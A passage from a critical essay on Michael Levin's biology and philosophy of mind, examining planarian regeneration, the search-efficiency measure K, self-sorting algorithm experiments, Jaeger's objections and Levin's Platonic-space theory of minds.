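Levin claims that his vocabulary led to experiments that other frameworks never suggested, and the flatworm work gives this some support. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* confirms that most current planarian experiments block or silence one protein at a time to find out what it does. Someone who thinks of the worm as a list of proteins has little reason to cut a treated animal again after the drug has gone, whereas the idea that the worm may have stored a memory gives an obvious reason to do so.

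The idea of steering the worm electrically is much older, however, and did not depend on TAME. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* notes that in the 1940s and 1950s Marsh and Beams applied electrical signals to control which end of a planarian fragment became the head.

An engineer could also have predicted the later results from plain control theory. Suppose the voltage pattern stores a target, and the worm compares its body with that target only after a wound. Changing the target would then leave an uninjured worm looking normal. The worm would regrow with the new body after the next cut, and again after later cuts, until the target was reset. A model with two stable states also predicts the persistence and the reversal, though it needs the extra assumption that cells respond to the state only after an injury. Nobody could have worked out in advance from either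 model, or from the word "memory", that voltage was the variable to change.

Levin could reasonably reply that his approach includes control theory and that "setpoint" already implies a goal. But on his own axis of persuadability, the two-headed worm belongs near the thermostat and far from the trained pigeon. It would belong closer to the pigeon if, for example, researchers repeatedly paired a harmless signal with the gap-junction blocker and the signal alone later produced two heads.

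### Search efficiency

To break the deadlock over whether cells have cognition, Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed in a 2025 paper that researchers stop arguing about it and measure how much better than chance a system is at reaching a target.

They begin by describing a problem space, which has five parts: the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system looks. Each move has a cost, in time or energy for example. Search efficiency, K, compares the average cost of reaching the target by random moves with the average cost for the actual system:

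K = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost for the system)

If blind search takes 10,000 steps and the system takes 100, the ratio is 100 and K is 2. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each increase of 1 means the system needs a tenth as many steps.

The paper also says that K adds up across independent stages of a task. That holds only if the ratios multiply, but when stages follow one another, their numbers of steps add. Doing the same task twice takes 20,000 blind steps against 200, so K is still 2, whereas adding the two K values would give 4.

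One of their two examples is a planarian in barium chloride, which blocks some of its ion channels. About 83 percent of worms in the original experiment lost their heads within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the barium, and the activity of about 2,700 genes had changed.

To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which is shorter by a factor of about 10²¹, so K is about 21. The paper at one point calls this saving "ten-billion-fold" (10¹⁰), which doesn't match its own figures.

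The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the number ten. If three genes were enough, K would be about 3. If the blind search had to choose ten from all 138,026 sequences in the data instead of the 2,700 that responded, K would be about 38. The worm does the same thing in each case. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline very conservative, but it assumes that only one combination works, and nobody knows how many do.

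A high score also doesn't show whether the worms or evolution did the searching. Planarians inherited machinery for correcting the balance of ions in their cells, so evolution may have done most of the searching long before anyone put a worm in barium. After 30 days in fresh water the worms lost their tolerance, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day. Faster recovery the second time would be a sign of memory, like the savings in the trained worms, but the paper gives no figure for it.

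The other example is an amoeba crawling 100 micrometers toward food. It takes about 100 seconds, while random wandering would take an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which gives a K of about 2.2. This baseline is much sounder because biologists have measured how fast such cells wander, and a different standard formula lowers K only to about 1.9.

But a ball rolling into a bowl can have a higher K than the amoeba. Suppose the inside of the bowl is divided into 10,000 small patches, and the bowl is filled with syrup so that the ball doesn't overshoot. The ball crosses about 50 patches from the rim to the bottom. A random walk from patch to patch would need roughly 30,000 steps, so the ball's K is about 2.8.

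Chis-Ciure and Levin could object that a ball can't roll uphill by itself, and that their method leaves physically impossible moves out of the blind search. The blind ball would then roll straight down too, and K would be 0. But an amoeba's chemistry also makes it move toward food, so anyone who counts that chemistry as a physical limit can reduce the amoeba's score to 0 in the same way. K therefore measures a system's skill only after someone has settled what the two sides were arguing about, which is what part of the system's behavior is skill and what part is physics.

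Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", and they see it as a strength that their method makes people state such choices openly. This is an improvement on arguing over the word "cognition". Levin's definition of intelligence, which includes getting past obstacles, would help to exclude the ball, since a small ridge in the bowl would stop it. The amoeba calculation doesn't include an obstacle, but an experiment could. If two systems faced the same new obstacle in the same problem space, the blind-search baseline would cancel out of the comparison, and the difference in K would depend only on how efficiently each reached the target.

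## Whether algorithms have minds, and the charge of panpsychism

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) put obstacles in the way of a computer program that sorts a list of numbers, a system with no biology in it. Levin likes such systems because they are transparent. A sorting program contains only the few lines that somebody wrote, so any ability beyond those lines should be easy to notice. In a living cell, such an ability could always come from a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

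### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang and colleagues gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a sorting rule, instead of using the normal single program that reads the whole list and moves the numbers around. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a neighbor whenever the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, it can only move left, and only once everything to its left is in order. In selection sort, it can jump over other numbers. Its target is initially the leftmost place. If the number there is larger, the two swap; otherwise the target shifts to the next place along.

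The researchers also froze up to three numbers to imitate damaged cells. Some frozen numbers could not start a swap but could be moved by others, and some could not move at all. The self-sorting lists had fewer errors at the end than lists sorted by the traditional programs, which may be useful for writing software for unreliable machines.

The claim about intelligence rests on what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, moving away from a goal for a while in order to reach it. They measured how well sorted each list was at every step and compared the size of each setback with the gain that followed. For bubble sort, the average score was 0.24 with nothing frozen, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three frozen numbers. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first two rules backtrack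 in response to obstacles, not at random.

Whether a list has had a setback depends on how one measures order. "Sortedness" in the study is the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number just before them, with the first number always counted as correct. It therefore compares only neighbors. Here is what happens when bubble sort puts the list 2, 4, 1, 3 in order:

| List | Sortedness | Out-of-order pairs in the whole list |
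|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap puts 1 ahead of 4, as any correct sort must, yet sortedness falls from 75 to 50 percent. It then rises by 50 points, so the study's formula gives a delayed gratification score of (50 − 25) ÷ 25 = 1, although there was no obstacle. The number of out-of-order pairs only goes down throughout the sort.

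This is true of longer lists too. When two neighbors in the wrong order swap places, their positions relative to every other number stay the same, so the total of out-of-order pairs drops by exactly one. The bubble and insertion rules allow only this kind of swap, so neither can ever increase the total, however many numbers are frozen. These are the two rules for which Zhang and colleagues found their trend.

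Levin could reply that any successful detour looks like steady progress on some measure. When a dog runs around a fence to reach food, its straight-line distance from the food grows, but the distance it still has to run shrinks. That is true, but the dog has to give up the direct route to food it can see and smell. A number in bubble sort never gives up a more direct route. It makes whatever swap its rule allows, and because it can only trade places with neighbors, it can't get past one that is completely stuck. Zhang and colleagues contrast their lists with William James's magnets, which pull toward each other and never go around a barrier, but bubble sort is closer to the magnets than to the dog.

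The trend is also small. Bubble sort scores 0.24 with no obstacles, about two-thirds of its score with three. The traditional programs show the same upward trend. Zhang and colleagues add that their rules are "purely open-loop", since they include no check on whether a number's moves have helped. The list as a whole doesn't have a goal under the stricter definition, which requires something to compare the present state with a stored target.

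### Like with like

The other surprise came from lists in which some numbers followed one rule and some another. Neither rule used any information about which rule neighboring numbers followed, yet numbers with the same rule tended to gather during the sort. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the share of numbers whose neighbor followed the same rule, which starts at about 0.5 in a random mix of two rules. The share peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection sort, 0.69 for selection and insertion, and 0.65 for bubble and insertion. In control lists, where the two groups had different labels but followed the same rule, the corresponding peaks were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61.

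The clustering is real but modest, and it has an ordinary explanation, which is that the algorithms sort at different speeds. Selection sort finishes in about 1,100 swaps, while the other two take about 2,450 and 2,480. If fast and slow runners start a marathon mixed together, the fast ones will soon be near one another even if none of them prefers to run in a group. As this explanation predicts, the effect was smallest when bubble sort was mixed with insertion sort, because their speeds are similar. When the researchers allowed repeated values, so that the final order no longer had to break up the clusters, the clusters lasted only in the mixes that included selection sort. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed could account for this.

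They nevertheless write of numbers "preferring to associate with their 'kin'". In *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin tells Resnik, a philosopher, that nobody wrote any code for such behavior, and that a company might charge one customer for the sorting and another for the extra behavior. Perhaps it could, but the extra behavior would still come from running the sorting algorithm.

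In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim objects that Levin is no longer studying the original algorithm once each number controls its own moves. The objection holds for the clustering, which can't occur when one program with one rule controls the list. It is weaker against delayed gratification, which the traditional programs also show by the study's measure.

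### Who sets the problem

Jaeger's objection to minds in algorithms would apply even if the numbers did make detours. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas algorithms get their goals from outside. A bacterium, for example, has to keep rebuilding its membrane and enzymes or it dies. Sugar matters to the bacterium because it needs sugar to survive, but nothing happens to a list of numbers that stays unsorted.

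In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues set numbers following one rule to sort upward and numbers following another to sort downward. The lists stabilized only partly sorted, with final sortedness between 38 and 74 percent depending on the mix of rules. The researchers chose both goals, and neither result was better or worse for the numbers.

In a blog post reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, Jaeger also claims that algorithms cannot frame their own problems or turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. This is the weaker half of his case, because better software could disprove it, and programs that turn a vague request into a plan of work already cast doubt on it. His argument about self-manufacture doesn't depend on what software can do, but it doesn't rule out all machines, since a robot that had to build and repair itself to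 keep going might meet his condition.

Jaeger's paper *The Cyborg Myth* bears on Levin's argument from hybrids of brain and robot. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he denies that people could seamlessly swap their parts for machine parts over time, and he considers the ability to judge which problems are relevant a basic difference between organisms and AI. If he is right, some of Levin's intermediate cases may be impossible to build, which would weaken the hybrid argument but not the evolutionary one.

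In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin answers that describing something as a "machine" suits some purposes and not others. He advises against hiring an orthopedic surgeon who doesn't think the body is a mechanical machine, or a psychotherapist who does. He also thinks formal models don't capture everything organisms or computers can do. So he and Jaeger agree that an algorithm doesn't fully describe a living thing. But Levin thinks it doesn't fully describe a computer either, and he offers the sorting study as evidence.

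The example of the surgeon and the psychotherapist shows that two descriptions of the same body can both be useful. It doesn't answer Jaeger's question, which is whether anything matters to the system, regardless of who is describing it.

Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post, "Why TAME is lame". Segall (2024), in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology*, calls the post caustic and its personal attacks unnecessary, though he shares some of its concerns. According to a participant in the forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, Jaeger accuses Levin of making bold claims about minds in cells and then, when pressed, retreating to ordinary talk of control loops. Jaeger calls the framework "vacuous" because it merely renames those loops as intelligence.

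Calling Levin's view "vacuous" is too strong, because a mouse passes his test for agency and a thermos fails it. The accusation that he retreats from his bold claim is better supported, since he has described cognitive claims as engineering protocols but has also recommended attention to the minds of cells. That accusation has fit him less well since 2025, because he now defends the bold claim openly.

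### From a tool to a metaphysics

In 2024 Segall thought Levin was "flirting with a panpsychist framework", but only as a tool, attributing mind to a system when doing so helped with predictions. The charge of panpsychism fails against that position, because someone who attributes mind to a system only to make predictions isn't claiming that it has experiences.

Levin goes further than this when he talks about consciousness. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary he verified in July 2026, says that cognition extends at least as far down as chemical networks and that consciousness "likely does as well". The claim about consciousness still doesn't extend to electrons or rocks, but success at predicting behavior can't support it.

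His later work goes much further. *Symposium on the Platonic Space* (Levin, 2025) describes a structured, non-physical space of patterns, which includes the properties of mathematical objects and perhaps "higher-agency patterns" that appear in the world as anatomy and behavior. He had introduced an early version of the theory that March in *Platonic space* (Levin, 2025), where he called his thoughts speculative and "very much in flux". A year later, in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (Levin, 2026), he wrote that he had doubted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for more than forty years, but had started speaking about it publicly only in 2025 because the ideas could now drive new research.

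Levin (2026) states this position most fully in *Ingressing Minds*, published in the journal *Philosophies* in September. He argues that some patterns on the same spectrum as mathematical truths are "kinds of minds", and that mind relates to body as mathematics relates to physics. In his view, these patterns shape machines as well as living things. He calls a pattern's entry into the physical world "ingression".

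Levin also applies this to experience, suggesting in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that consciousness is "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world". Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* quotes him as saying that bodies don't create minds or even have them, because "minds are the patterns". On this view, people who build a robot or an AI, or have a child, provide an interface for patterns that already exist.

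Levin locates minds outside matter rather than within it, so "panpsychism" is not quite the right name for his view. In that respect he is closer to a dualist, who thinks mind and matter are different kinds of thing. But his own paper now supports critics who used the word to mean that he treats mind as basic and widespread.

Quanta Magazine reported on the reception in November 2026. Levin had written on X that, of all his unpopular positions, "this one has by far generated the most pushback". He apologized to collaborators and colleagues for any "shrapnel" and added, "Time will tell if this pans out or not; I've placed my bets."

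### From numbers to minds

Levin begins his argument with mathematics. He points out that changing the constants of physics at the Big Bang could not have changed the value of the number e, roughly 2.718. He concludes that physical facts don't determine all the facts.

Mathematical facts also affect living things. Resnik gives the example of cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. A predator whose numbers peak every five years would meet 15-year cicadas every time they emerged, but 17-year cicadas only every fifth time. The explanation of why 17 is prime comes from mathematics, not biology.

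Many philosophers agree with Levin that mathematical objects exist independently of the physical world, but they usually add that these objects don't affect it. Levin seems to think they do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 474*, quotes him as writing that Platonic forms "inject information and influence into physical events".

*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, rejects this step. It argues that mathematics describes the world extremely well but has no causal force, and that the same patterns appear in different materials because similar physical constraints apply to them. An example Levin gave Segall shows the difference. He said that evolution needs to find only two angles of a triangle and gets the third for free, saving a third of the effort. But any two angles of a triangle determine the third, so it doesn't have to come from anywhere else and there was no extra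 effort to save.

Levin's biological argument concerns creatures with no history of selection. Evolution explains a frog's features by what happened to its ancestors, but xenobots have no xenobot ancestors, so he asks when the "computational cost" of their abilities was incurred. Some biologists would answer that it was incurred while frogs were evolving. Levin thinks this answer undermines the theory of evolution, which is supposed to explain a creature's particular features by its particular past.

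He expects too much of evolutionary theory. Evolution explains why people have nimble fingers, and nimble fingers can type, even though typing never helped anyone's ancestors survive. In the same way, selection gave frog embryos cilia and skin cells that stick together, and a loose ball of such cells will swim. Why the ball takes one form and not another is a good question, but developmental biologists can study it without supposing that the answer lies outside the physical world.

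Levin concedes to Resnik that arguing for Platonism from xenobots is "really hard". He expects the firm evidence to come from very simple programs, where he can compare the computation that people put in with what they get out. When they spoke, he had published one such study, on sorting algorithms. The delayed gratification it reports depends on the choice of measure, and the clustering probably comes from differences in speed, so the study gives the Platonic theory little support.

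His remaining step is to extend the argument from numbers to minds. He thinks it arbitrary to assume that the space contains only mathematical patterns, and he wants that assumption tested. This is fair, but mathematicians can prove things about e without building anything, whereas nobody has a comparable way to study a mind apart from a body or machine that behaves as though it had one.

### What the extra realm predicts

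Nathan Sweet, commenting on Segall's essay, imagines an engineer whose program designs bridges. She explains that the program works by searching a Platonic space where all possible bridges already exist. Sweet asks whether her explanation changes any prediction about which bridges the program will find or how long it will take. If it doesn't, the Platonic space adds nothing to the explanation. If the space does influence physical events, he argues, that influence should appear in an accounting of energy.

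Levin tells Resnik that he isn't proposing anything that breaks physics, and that a skeptic who looks closely enough will see only chemistry. This makes the second half of Sweet's dilemma easy to avoid, but the first half harder to avoid. Sweet also worries about who else will use the argument. Advocates of intelligent design have long argued that the eye is too well organized for ordinary mechanisms to explain, so something beyond them must be at work, and Sweet sees the same structure in Levin's argument. Levin doesn't infer a designer, but he also hasn't said what result would count against his inference.

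Levin's defense is that perspectives lead to experiments. In the Game of Life, a computer world of black and white squares, patterns called gliders travel across the grid. He says that someone who believed only in individual squares would never think of building a computer out of gliders, as people have done. This is a good argument for paying attention to gliders, but every glider consists of squares following the rules, and the people who built the computer didn't need to believe that gliders came from anywhere else.

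On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Levin admits that he can't disprove the alternative view that surprising abilities are simply regularities of the physical world. He finds that view "defeatist and anti-science" because it treats new abilities as a random collection. He prefers the idea of a structured space that researchers can explore systematically. He says, "I can't prove it," but thinks it is more useful.

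He is right to appeal to usefulness, since that is the standard TAME sets. But his defense combines the idea that the possible forms and behaviors have a structure worth mapping with the idea that this structure is non-physical and contains minds. A physicalist can accept the first idea without the second, and still draw the same map and run the same experiments. Resnik comes close to saying so when he remarks that physics may turn out to explain everything, and that this would not be a bad thing.

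By Levin's own test, then, the idea of structure may well prove useful, but the idea of a non-physical realm has not yet done so. It would if it let researchers predict what some new creature or program would do, and physicalist models of the same system did not. Zhang and colleagues predict that mixing stem cells from two flatworm species in one body would produce a patchwork of islands, each with the identity of one species, even if the cells did not differ in how they stick together. The experiment would be worth doing, but the prediction comes from the sorting program, and a physicalist could have made it too.
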